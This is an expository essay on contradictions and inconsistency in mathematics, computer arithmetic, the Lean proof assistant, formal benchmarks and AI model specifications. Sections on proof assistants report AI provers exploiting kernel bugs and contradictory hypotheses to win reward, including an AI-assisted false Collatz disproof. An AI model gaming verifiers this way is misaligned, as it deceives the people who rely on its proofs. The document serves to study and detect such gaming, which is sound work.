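Everyday speakers accept premises much like Parikh's. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never makes a heap out of something that wasn't one, yet a million grains piled together are a heap. In 1975 the philosopher Michael Dummett discussed a version about numbers under the name "Wang's paradox", in which zero is small, and if n is small then so is n + 1, so every number is small. Sazonov's example is that a baby will still be a baby in a month, but not in a hundred months.

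Parikh's theorem does not explain people's good sense about heaps, because reaching the contradiction doesn't require applying the second premise a million times. If adding one grain never makes a heap, then adding two never does, and therefore adding four never does. After twenty doublings, which take about a minute to go through, the argument covers 1,048,576 grains, and people who hear it still call the pile a heap. They reject the conclusion because they can see that it is false, much as Norton's physicists rejected forces that made no physical sense.

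Dummett argued against strict finitism, the view that the only numbers are those we can construct in practice. He held that "small" is too vague for any coherent theory of this kind. *A potentialist conception of ultrafinitism* (Hamkins, 2025) quotes the logician Harvey Friedman's story of how one strict finitist, Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, dealt with this problem. Friedman asked him whether 2¹ was real, then 2², then 2³, intending to continue to 2¹⁰⁰ and find out where he drew the line. Yessenin-Volpin said yes every time but took longer over each answer, and Friedman realised that he would never get very far.

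Some present-day supporters of the view, now usually called ultrafinitism, propose axioms like Parikh's with 2¹⁰⁰ as the number that is not feasible. Hamkins reports that many mathematicians dismiss these theories as obviously inconsistent, and that supporters reply that only proofs of feasible length count. Hamkins considers this circular, since one would need to know what is feasible before stating the theory that is supposed to explain feasibility. Ultrafinitists answer that ordinary logic is circular in the same way, because it takes arithmetic for granted to describe formulas and proofs. Hamkins considers the dispute a standstill. Parikh's theorem avoids this problem because it is a result of ordinary mathematics about the lengths of proofs, and one can accept it without doubting that large numbers exist.

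Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, removes the contradiction by interpreting vague predicates using nonstandard models of arithmetic, which contain extra numbers greater than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If "small" applies to the ordinary numbers and not to the extra ones, both of Dummett's premises are true and some numbers are still not small. This does not make Parikh's axioms consistent, because his θ is an ordinary number.

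In *Feasible constructivism*, Gorbow and Linnebo (2026) apply feasibility to procedures instead of numbers. A procedure is feasible if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of its input. Every number then has a successor, and there is no boundary between small and large numbers from which to derive the paradox. In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) defend the same standard but admit that what counts as feasible varies with the context. In one branch of computer science, even reading the whole input counts as too much work.

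### Computer arithmetic

Computers also treat large numbers differently from small ones. Most programs store numbers with fractional parts in a format called double precision, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, but not the next one. A computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ in this format rounds the result to 2⁵³. Anyone who takes the equation 2⁵³ + 1 = 2⁵³ literally can subtract 2⁵³ from both sides and get 1 = 0.

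The computer never derives 1 = 0 in this way, because it calculates with particular numbers and does not do algebra. It evaluates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ as 0 and 1 + (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) as 1, although the two expressions are equal in ordinary arithmetic. The contradiction appears only when somebody treats the rounded results as exact and combines them with the ordinary laws of arithmetic.

Programmers have two main ways to avoid this. One is to keep every whole number in a calculation, including the intermediate results, smaller than 2⁵³, so that double-precision addition and multiplication exactly match ordinary arithmetic. The other is to keep track of the rounding. Within the format's normal range, each operation gives the exact answer to within one part in 2⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. When a program adds up a million positive numbers, the accumulated error is at most about one part in 10¹⁰. A programmer who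 reasons this way stays consistent by claiming only that the computed sum is close to the true one, never that 2⁵³ + 1 equals 2⁵³.

Rosinger (2008), in *On the Safe Use of Inconsistent Mathematics*, takes the literal view. On this account, computers follow the usual axioms for whole numbers together with the axiom that some very large number M satisfies M + 1 = M. These axioms contradict each other, yet people fly in aircraft designed with such machines. Rosinger argues that this is safe because programmers make sure that their calculations never reach M. (The description fits double precision better than ordinary computer integers, which on most machines wrap round to the other end of their range when they overflow.)

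Programmers are safe because they work in a consistent fragment, the arithmetic of numbers well below M. The length of proofs does not protect them, because M + 1 = M immediately contradicts the usual axioms, which prove that no number equals its successor.

Rosinger also proposes a general method based on length. It ranks each conclusion by how many rounds of deduction are needed to reach it from the axioms, and then by the total length of the formulas involved. The threshold is the rank of the lowest-ranked conclusion that does not follow from any consistent selection of the axioms. By definition, every conclusion ranked below the threshold follows from a consistent selection. Applying the method requires a lower bound on the threshold, but Rosinger explains only how to find an upper bound. Parikh's theorem is valuable because it provides a lower bound, though only for theories like his.

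Error bounds also depend on how long a calculation runs. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer's 24-bit register cut the expansion short, which made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the calculated time was wrong by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system looked for it in the wrong place.

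The error mattered mainly because an update had introduced a more accurate conversion in some parts of the program but not others, so the computer was working with two conflicting values for the time. The program predicted where a missile would be by subtracting one time from another, and if it had converted both the same way, their nearly equal errors would have cancelled. Soon after a restart the conflicting values were almost equal, and the difference grew too slowly for anyone to notice it from one hour to the next. Four days before the attack, the office in charge of the Patriot had warned users that very long running times could make the system look in the wrong place, but it did not tell them how long was too long.

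## Proof assistants and contradictory problem statements

A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs line by line. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). AI systems now write Lean proofs far longer than anyone will read. Anthropic's system, for example, produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the theory behind Lean, the program that implements it and the formal statement of the theorem, any of which can contain a contradiction.

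### What the kernel certifies

Lean is based on type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type of natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that the expression has the right type. A small part of the program, the kernel, makes this final check. The rest of Lean helps people find and write proofs, and mistakes there do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad proofs that result.

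Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. A proof of False would be a contradiction, from which every other statement could be proved. Russell's paradox does not provide such a proof, because writing down a set like Russell's is a syntax error in type theory. Hales also cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates ZFC into a type theory of Lean's kind, and a version of that type theory back into ZFC with some very large sets added. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in ZFC with those sets.

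The kernel checks only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

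The kernel does not compare a formal proof with the written proof it came from either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the company's written proof. If they are right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem stated in Lean, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

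### Two inconsistent ancestors

Lean's treatment of functions goes back to an inconsistent logic that Alonzo Church published in 1932. Church hoped to avoid Russell's paradox by starting from functions instead of sets and by restricting the law that every statement is either true or false. In 1935 his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that every statement was provable in the system. Church dropped the logical axioms and kept the rules for functions, now known as the lambda calculus. In this notation, λx. x + 1 is the function that adds 1, and applying it to 3 gives 3 + 1. In 1936 Church and Rosser proved that simplifying an expression in different orders never gives two different final results, so the calculus cannot make all expressions equal. Kleene's earlier definitions of arithmetical functions in Church's system survived because they used only the rules for functions.

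In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, which was a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it by adapting the Burali-Forti paradox about the set of all ordinals. With a type of all types, one can arrange all well-ordered collections in a single ordering that is also one of the things it orders, and so comes before itself. Martin-Löf's proof that every calculation in his theory ends, which would have ruled out a contradiction, relied on the same faulty principle. He later replaced the type of all types with a series of levels, each a member of the next. The ordering of everything at one level then belongs to a higher level, which removes the contradiction. Lean uses levels of this kind.

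Church's and Martin-Löf's theories were faulty because someone could follow their rules correctly and still derive a contradiction. Removing it meant changing the rules. In July 2026, Lean turned out to accept a proof of False for a different reason.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

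On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. The Lean kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language as a second check on Lean proofs. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean's creator describes the episode in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

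The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. Users define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The type is nested if its members can contain, say, lists of other members, as a folder can contain a list of other folders. The kernel handles such a type by constructing an auxiliary one. This construction sometimes dropped part of the original definition before the kernel checked it. Someone could put an expression of the wrong type in that part and get the kernel to accept a proof of False. Lean's front end, which processes what users ordinarily write, checks that part, so anyone exploiting the bug had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

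Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug that left a type name unverified in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof placed such an expression in the part that Lean's kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

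According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found an earlier kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and the developers made six more fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of them as fixes for soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a false theorem, and a fourth as a possible soundness fix. Only one of the six affected users of comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

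De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more routes to False, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models and the developers closed in September. One involved a counter in computer memory that returned to zero if a program increased it far enough. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this could lead to a proof of False. No theory of types contains such a counter, so the fault was clearly in Lean's implementation.

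### A faulty program and a faulty theory

De Moura calls the Collatz bug "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". Fixing an implementation bug only makes the program follow its intended rules, so every proof that obeyed those rules remains valid. Repairing the theory itself would change what follows from the assumptions, and people could lose theorems that they had proved correctly under the old rules.

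One can also describe the bug in the terms used for Frege and the calculus. Everything the faulty kernel would accept forms an inconsistent theory that includes Lean's intended theory. If the intended theory is consistent, users who wrote proofs in the ordinary way were working in a consistent fragment, even if they didn't know about the bug, because the front end rejected the definitions that led out of it. Users who deliberately bypassed the front end did not have this protection.

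In August, however, nobody had proved the relevant part of the intended theory consistent. Mario Carneiro had been working for years on lean4lean, a formal description of Lean's type theory with a proof that a kernel implements it, but the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. Lean4lean's kernel had the same bug because it copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people worried about the theory of nested types itself. Breitner, a Lean developer, thought the theory plausible all along and blamed the program's complicated bookkeeping.

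In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) draws a different lesson. Paulson works on Isabelle, another proof assistant, which keeps users' inductive types out of the kernel and constructs each one from a few basic axioms. A mistake in the construction therefore makes a proof fail and cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel instead provides inductive types as a basic feature. Paulson compares this with what Russell called the advantages of theft over honest toil. It is less work, but every feature added to the kernel has to be correct.

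Paulson also doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble, because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. The checker nanoda had rejected the false proofs that used any of the bugs from Selsam's first search, but it accepted a false proof based on one of the September bugs. A second checker helps when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes, but people who write checkers for the same theory may misunderstand the same difficult point.

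### Rechecking the existing theorems

On 15 October, Lean's developers announced two kernels with proofs of their reliability. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If the set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a collection containing a proof of False, because such a collection has no model. Gödel's second theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

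Breitner had first tried a different design, in which the checker justified every step in a simple system of set theory. This would have shown that each accepted proof was sound without showing anything about the checker in general. The design worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow. The work also produced a tool that constructs inductive types from five basic ones, much as Paulson recommends.

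The proof about con-leche leaves two gaps. The official Lean kernel checked it, so a bug there could in principle have let a mistake through, although the known bugs only matter when somebody constructs a proof to exploit them. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also be faulty. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, is the second verified kernel. A false proof would now have to get past two programs that depend on different compilers.

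Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and de Moura's announcement mentions no theorem that failed. One would expect this if the bugs were only in the program. The September bugs, for instance, did not affect a project that checked only its own ordinary source code. They required deliberately constructed input, which Mathlib's contributors had no reason to write.

The largest AI-written projects are harder to recheck. De Moura says the present way of using external kernels does not scale to projects the size of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and one recent project has more than 50 million lines. But verified kernels are already used to check important new results. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians checked it with con-leche. A verified kernel rules out arguments like Colyvan's joke proof of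 the same hypothesis, which derived it from Russell's paradox.

### Problems whose hypotheses contradict each other

Even a perfect kernel accepts vacuous theorems, which hold only because their hypotheses cannot all be true. One example is the theorem that every natural number smaller than 0 is prime. No natural number is smaller than 0, so the hypothesis yields False, and from False one can derive that the number is prime.

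A vacuous theorem does not make Lean's theory inconsistent. Its proof is a function that returns a result only when given proofs of all the hypotheses, and nobody can supply them all. Other theorems in the library are therefore safe. But people may mistake the theorem for a discovery about something that exists, or credit an AI prover with solving a problem it did not solve.

AI developers test provers on benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, Lean could confirm a serious defect, such as a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an unsound axiom. These totals count some defects more than once because several versions contain the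 same problems.

Contradictory hypotheses account for only some of the 398. Half, 199, involve axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, and 79 statements have counterexamples. Most of the unconfirmed findings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean, 2 − 3 in the natural numbers and 2/0 both equal 0. Allowing division by zero causes no contradiction, because the rule for cancelling a divisor still requires the divisor to be nonzero. But a statement that uses such an expression may not mean what its author intended.

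One contradiction was in CombiBench, a benchmark of counting and arrangement problems. An early version of one problem concerned a sequence W that repeats every N steps, where N is the smallest number with this property. The formal version expressed "smallest" by adding the hypothesis that W does not repeat every N′ steps for any N′ smaller than N. When N is positive, this includes N′ = 0, and the hypothesis fails because every sequence repeats after zero steps. A prover could derive False and then whatever the problem asked for, without any combinatorics. The author presumably meant only positive N′, and a human reader is likely to assume this without noticing the omission.

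Defects can also lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed problems that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. An error that makes a statement false gets in the way of anyone who tries to prove it, as with the wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. But contradictory hypotheses make the proof easier, so a successful proof may hide the mistake.

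This makes a proof weaker evidence that its formal statement is right. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim they have carefully checked all the important definitions, and the existence of the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable if a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false, but the proof would be no evidence if a mistake had made the theorem vacuous.

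Contradictions can also spread from one benchmark problem to another. Authors often mark a missing proof with the word "sorry", which makes Lean treat the statement as an axiom that later proofs can use. One ProverBench statement implies that x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ whenever whole numbers x and y satisfy x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, with no condition on u or n. This is false for x = 1, y = 0, u = 0 and n = 1. If a prover could use the statement as an axiom, it could derive False and solve every later problem in the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a different keyword, which records a statement without allowing its use in proofs.

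### Replacing the goal with an arbitrary statement

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a simple test for vacuous theorems. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with a new statement, VacQ, about which Lean has no information, and reruns the finished proof. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion and most likely derived False from the hypotheses.

In the CombiBench problem, a vacuous proof would apply the faulty hypothesis to N′ = 0, derive False and conclude whatever the problem asked for. If VacQ replaces that conclusion, the same steps prove VacQ. A proof that established something about the sequence would fail, because the hypotheses don't mention VacQ. The test uses explosion to detect contradictions, since only contradictory hypotheses could prove an unrelated statement.

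Mei and Douglas added the test after an AI reviewer missed a contradiction. They were translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, and one entry concerned the points where functions called the Fresnel integrals equal zero. One AI model translated the Lean statement back into English, and another compared the result with the original and rated it faithful. But one hypothesis required a list to contain all the zeros, another specified their order, and no list could satisfy both. Mei and Douglas discovered this only when they reviewed the proof.

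The reviewer's mistake is understandable because each hypothesis can look like a fair translation of part of the original, and the conflict appears only when someone reasons from several of them together. Searching for a proof requires such reasoning, but comparing the two texts does not. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked AI models to find defects by reading, the models detected formalization errors, which include contradictory hypotheses, far less reliably than missing conditions or mismatched definitions.

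The test needs a finished proof, and it can detect only a contradiction that the proof uses. If a proof reaches its conclusion from one hypothesis, it passes the test even if two other hypotheses contradict each other. The test can also flag a good theorem. For example, a mathematician may express that no fraction squares to 2 by assuming that such a fraction exists and making False the conclusion. A person has to recognise that this contradiction is intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead check the hypotheses before anyone attempts a proof, but by Church's theorem no such method can decide in every case whether the hypotheses conflict.

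Mei and Douglas combine the test with AI review and numerical checks of formulas. On a set of statements from their own project, the combined method accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong, while GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. However, the combined method also flagged 45 per cent of the correct statements.

### Why provers find contradictions that readers miss

Developers train many AI provers by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when Lean accepts a proof. The reward is the same whether the proof uses the intended idea or derives False from a careless hypothesis. Any conclusion, however hard, follows from False, so a prover that learns to look for conflicting hypotheses can try this on every problem.

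Human readers use their knowledge of the subject to interpret a statement. They know that a period of zero is pointless, so they read "every smaller number" as "every smaller positive number" and work on the intended problem. This resembles Norton's content-driven control, and it protects the reader from the bad conclusion but also hides the error. A prover works with the literal statement and has no basis for correcting it unless it has been trained to infer the intended meaning.

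There is some evidence that provers benefit from such openings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained in this way, relied on a bug that let Lean report success although the kernel had not checked a complete proof. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases the reward. In another case, the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the discrepancy until the system found a trivial proof.

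These cases do not show that the reward is the cause. Ordinary proof search tries simple methods first, and these are often enough to expose contradictory hypotheses, so an untrained program might find them too. Measuring the difference would require comparing the same model before and after training. Breitner, writing in December 2026, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But exploiting a kernel bug takes deliberate work, while a prover can use a contradictory hypothesis without doing anything unusual, and the resulting proof is correct by Lean's rules.

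A specialised prover takes a formal statement and returns a proof, so it cannot report that the statement is defective. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a general-purpose language model access to Lean and lets researchers discuss the work with it. While helping a cryptographer formalise a result about matrices, the system revealed a gap in the informal argument. A system of this kind can also report that the premises conflict. But its automatic verifier accepts any proof that compiles without errors or missing steps, including a vacuous one. Developers who want a prover to report contradictions therefore have to reward it for doing so, for example by running the vacuity check during training and treating "these hypotheses contradict each other" as a separate answer.

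## Written rules for AI behaviour that conflict

Instructions that contradict each other are impossible to follow, although a theorem is easy to prove from contradictory hypotheses. AI developers write long lists of instructions, known as model specifications, and use them to train and test their models. OpenAI publishes its *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Two reasonable rules in such a document may conflict only in a situation that its writers never considered.

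Rules are neither true nor false, so the definition of inconsistency has to change slightly. Two rules are inconsistent if some possible situation triggers both of them and no action satisfies both. Suppose a hospital requires its night nurse to answer every call bell within two minutes and never to leave a patient who is having a seizure. On a ward with one nurse, these rules can work for years, until somebody rings while another patient is having a seizure that lasts more than two minutes. The nurse then has to break one of the rules. They were inconsistent from the start, because this situation was always possible.

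In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a weaker definition, under which a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in at least one possible world. The hospital's rules pass this test because in some possible world nobody ever rings during a seizure. Marcus wanted to show that a moral dilemma does not discredit the principles that lead to it. The stricter definition is more useful to an AI developer because a model with millions of users will encounter many unlikely situations.

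### Two fairness rules for risk scores

Mathematicians can prove that some rules conflict. American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and two rules for such scores both look like plain requirements of equal treatment:

- **Equal precision.** Among people whom the score labels high risk, the same share must go on to reoffend in every group.
- **Equal error rates.** The miss rate (the share of reoffenders labelled low risk) must be the same in every group, and so must the false-positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk).

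Take two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 50% reoffend, and in group B 25% do. These shares are the groups' base rates. Suppose the score has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (80%) | 400 | 200 |
| Everyone labelled high risk (so that 80% reoffend) | 500 | 250 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 100 | 50 |
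| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

Someone who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in group B. A better algorithm with equal precision and equal miss rates would have the same problem unless it made no false accusations at all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If p is the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate, the false-positive rate is

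FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

When precision and miss rate are the same in both groups, the false-positive rates differ only because of the factor p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. This factor is 1 for group A and ⅓ for group B. So a score that catches at least one reoffender can satisfy both rules only if the base rates are equal or it never labels a non-reoffender high risk.

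Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They require calibration, which means that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also require reoffenders to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score, y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which can be rearranged as

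y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p).

For group A this gives y = 1 − x, and for group B it gives y = (1 − x)/3. Both hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. Aiming for approximate fairness doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

A court that adopted both rules while the base rates were equal could follow them for years. If arrests then rose in one group, the court could no longer follow both, even though nobody had changed the rules or the score.

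### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict came to light in a public argument in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe, using records from Broward County, Florida. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45% of black defendants who were not arrested again within two years had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

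Northpointe replied that COMPAS was racially neutral because its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own figures supported this, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. ProPublica was applying the rule about error rates, while Northpointe was applying the rule about precision. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four groups of researchers soon independently concluded that no score could satisfy both rules when the groups' arrest rates differ.

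In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By Chouldechova's formula, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a much smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. So the theorem made only some of the disparity unavoidable. The 1.6 is approximate because *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, with little effect on the error rates. Chouldechova also reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. Precision was then 69% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which breaks Northpointe's rule.

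Researchers in educational testing had found a similar conflict 45 years earlier. Under one of their criteria, a test was fair if a given score predicted the same later performance in every group. Another required the share of each group that passed to match the share that would succeed. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that the two criteria are incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership, which are almost the same exceptions as in 2016. But *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how this research stopped after 1976, partly because nobody could say which criterion to prefer. The people who later designed and judged risk scores could therefore be unaware of the conflict, even though specialists had proved it.

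### From one conflict to every obligation

The nurse's predicament is a moral dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines as a case in which somebody is required to do each of two actions and can do either, but not both. Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, does not allow dilemmas. In the notation used here, O(A) means "A is obligatory", and B can be any statement.

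1. O(A).
2. O(not-A).
3. O(A and not-A). (If two things are each obligatory, it is obligatory to do both.)
4. "A and not-A" implies B. (This is explosion.)
5. O(B). (Whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.)

If a model must return a program unchanged and must also not return it unchanged, then it must insult the user and must also not insult the user, since B could be either. Logicians call this deontic explosion. Standard deontic logic also has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, which lines 1 and 2 already contradict. Dropping that axiom does not prevent the explosion, because none of the five lines uses it.

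Some logicians reject line 3. They accept that the nurse ought to answer the bell and ought to stay with the patient, but say it does not follow that the nurse ought to do both. This fits the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, but it also blocks ordinary reasoning. Suppose a model must either answer a medical question or refer the user to a doctor, and it must not answer. It should follow that the model must refer the user, but deriving this requires combining the two obligations. A compromise is to combine obligations only when it is possible to fulfil them together.

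Others reject the rule behind line 5. The philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1944 that under this rule, someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it, which sounds wrong. But without the rule, someone who ought to post a letter and pay the rent might not be obliged to pay the rent. A paraconsistent logic blocks line 4 instead, but keeps the impossible obligation in line 3.

Unlike these changes, a priority ranking helps the nurse decide what to do. If staying with the patient ranks above answering the bell, the duty to answer lapses whenever the two conflict, so lines 1 and 2 never both hold. OpenAI uses this method in the *Model Spec*, where each section has one of five authority levels: root, system, developer, user or guideline. If rules from different levels conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence.

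### Looking for conflicts where models disagree

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for conflicts indirectly, by finding requests on which models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% of its IT costs. They then added versions that leaned towards one value or the other, and selected a varied subset of more than 300,000 scenarios.

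Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. An AI model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed. On more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

Three AI judges then decided by majority whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the *Model Spec*. All five answers failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. In a finer comparison, this rate rose from 0.7% where disagreement was low to 9.7% where it was high. The study reports these increases as about 5 and 13 times.

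If five models try different approaches and all of them fail, there may be no approach that complies. For example, some requests could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, so refusing them breaks the rule to assume the best intentions and granting them breaks the rules on safety. But a sixth approach might still comply, and models also break rules they could have followed. *BMMS* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o violated the *Model Spec*'s hard constraints 1.9 times as often as two Claude models, so flaws in the document do not explain all of GPT-4o's violations.

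The judges are another weak point. They could call an answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the study counted "ambiguous" as a failure. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer because everything in it was correct, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because of what it left out. If one judge's objection was enough to count an answer as a failure, the 9.7% became 49.4%. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) notes that no authoritative list of correct verdicts exists, so it tests only whether a judge's verdict on a whole set of rules agrees with its verdicts on the separate rules.

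Disagreement between models is a good way to find requests worth examining, but it is poor evidence that two rules conflict. It can also miss conflicts, because the models don't disagree if they all break the same rule in the same way.

### Reading the rules themselves

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the August 2026 version of the *Model Spec* for conflicting rules. They divided the text into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. These rules form more than 80,000 pairs, most of them about unrelated matters, so they sorted the rules by topic and authority level into 32 groups of 5 to 26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checked each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied and why no behaviour satisfied both,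 and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict.

The checks produced 13 candidate conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. The confirmed example that Xie and colleagues discuss most concerns comments in code. Suppose a user submits this program and asks for explanatory comments, with nothing but the code in the reply:

```
def area(r)
    return 3.14 * r * r
```

The first line lacks the colon that Python requires, so the program will not run. One rule forbids the model from changing any part of a text that the user did not ask it to change. Another requires that code meant for use "should typically be executable with no syntax errors". The model must break one of these rules, because fixing the program means adding a colon the user did not ask for. A note after the program would break the instruction to return only code.

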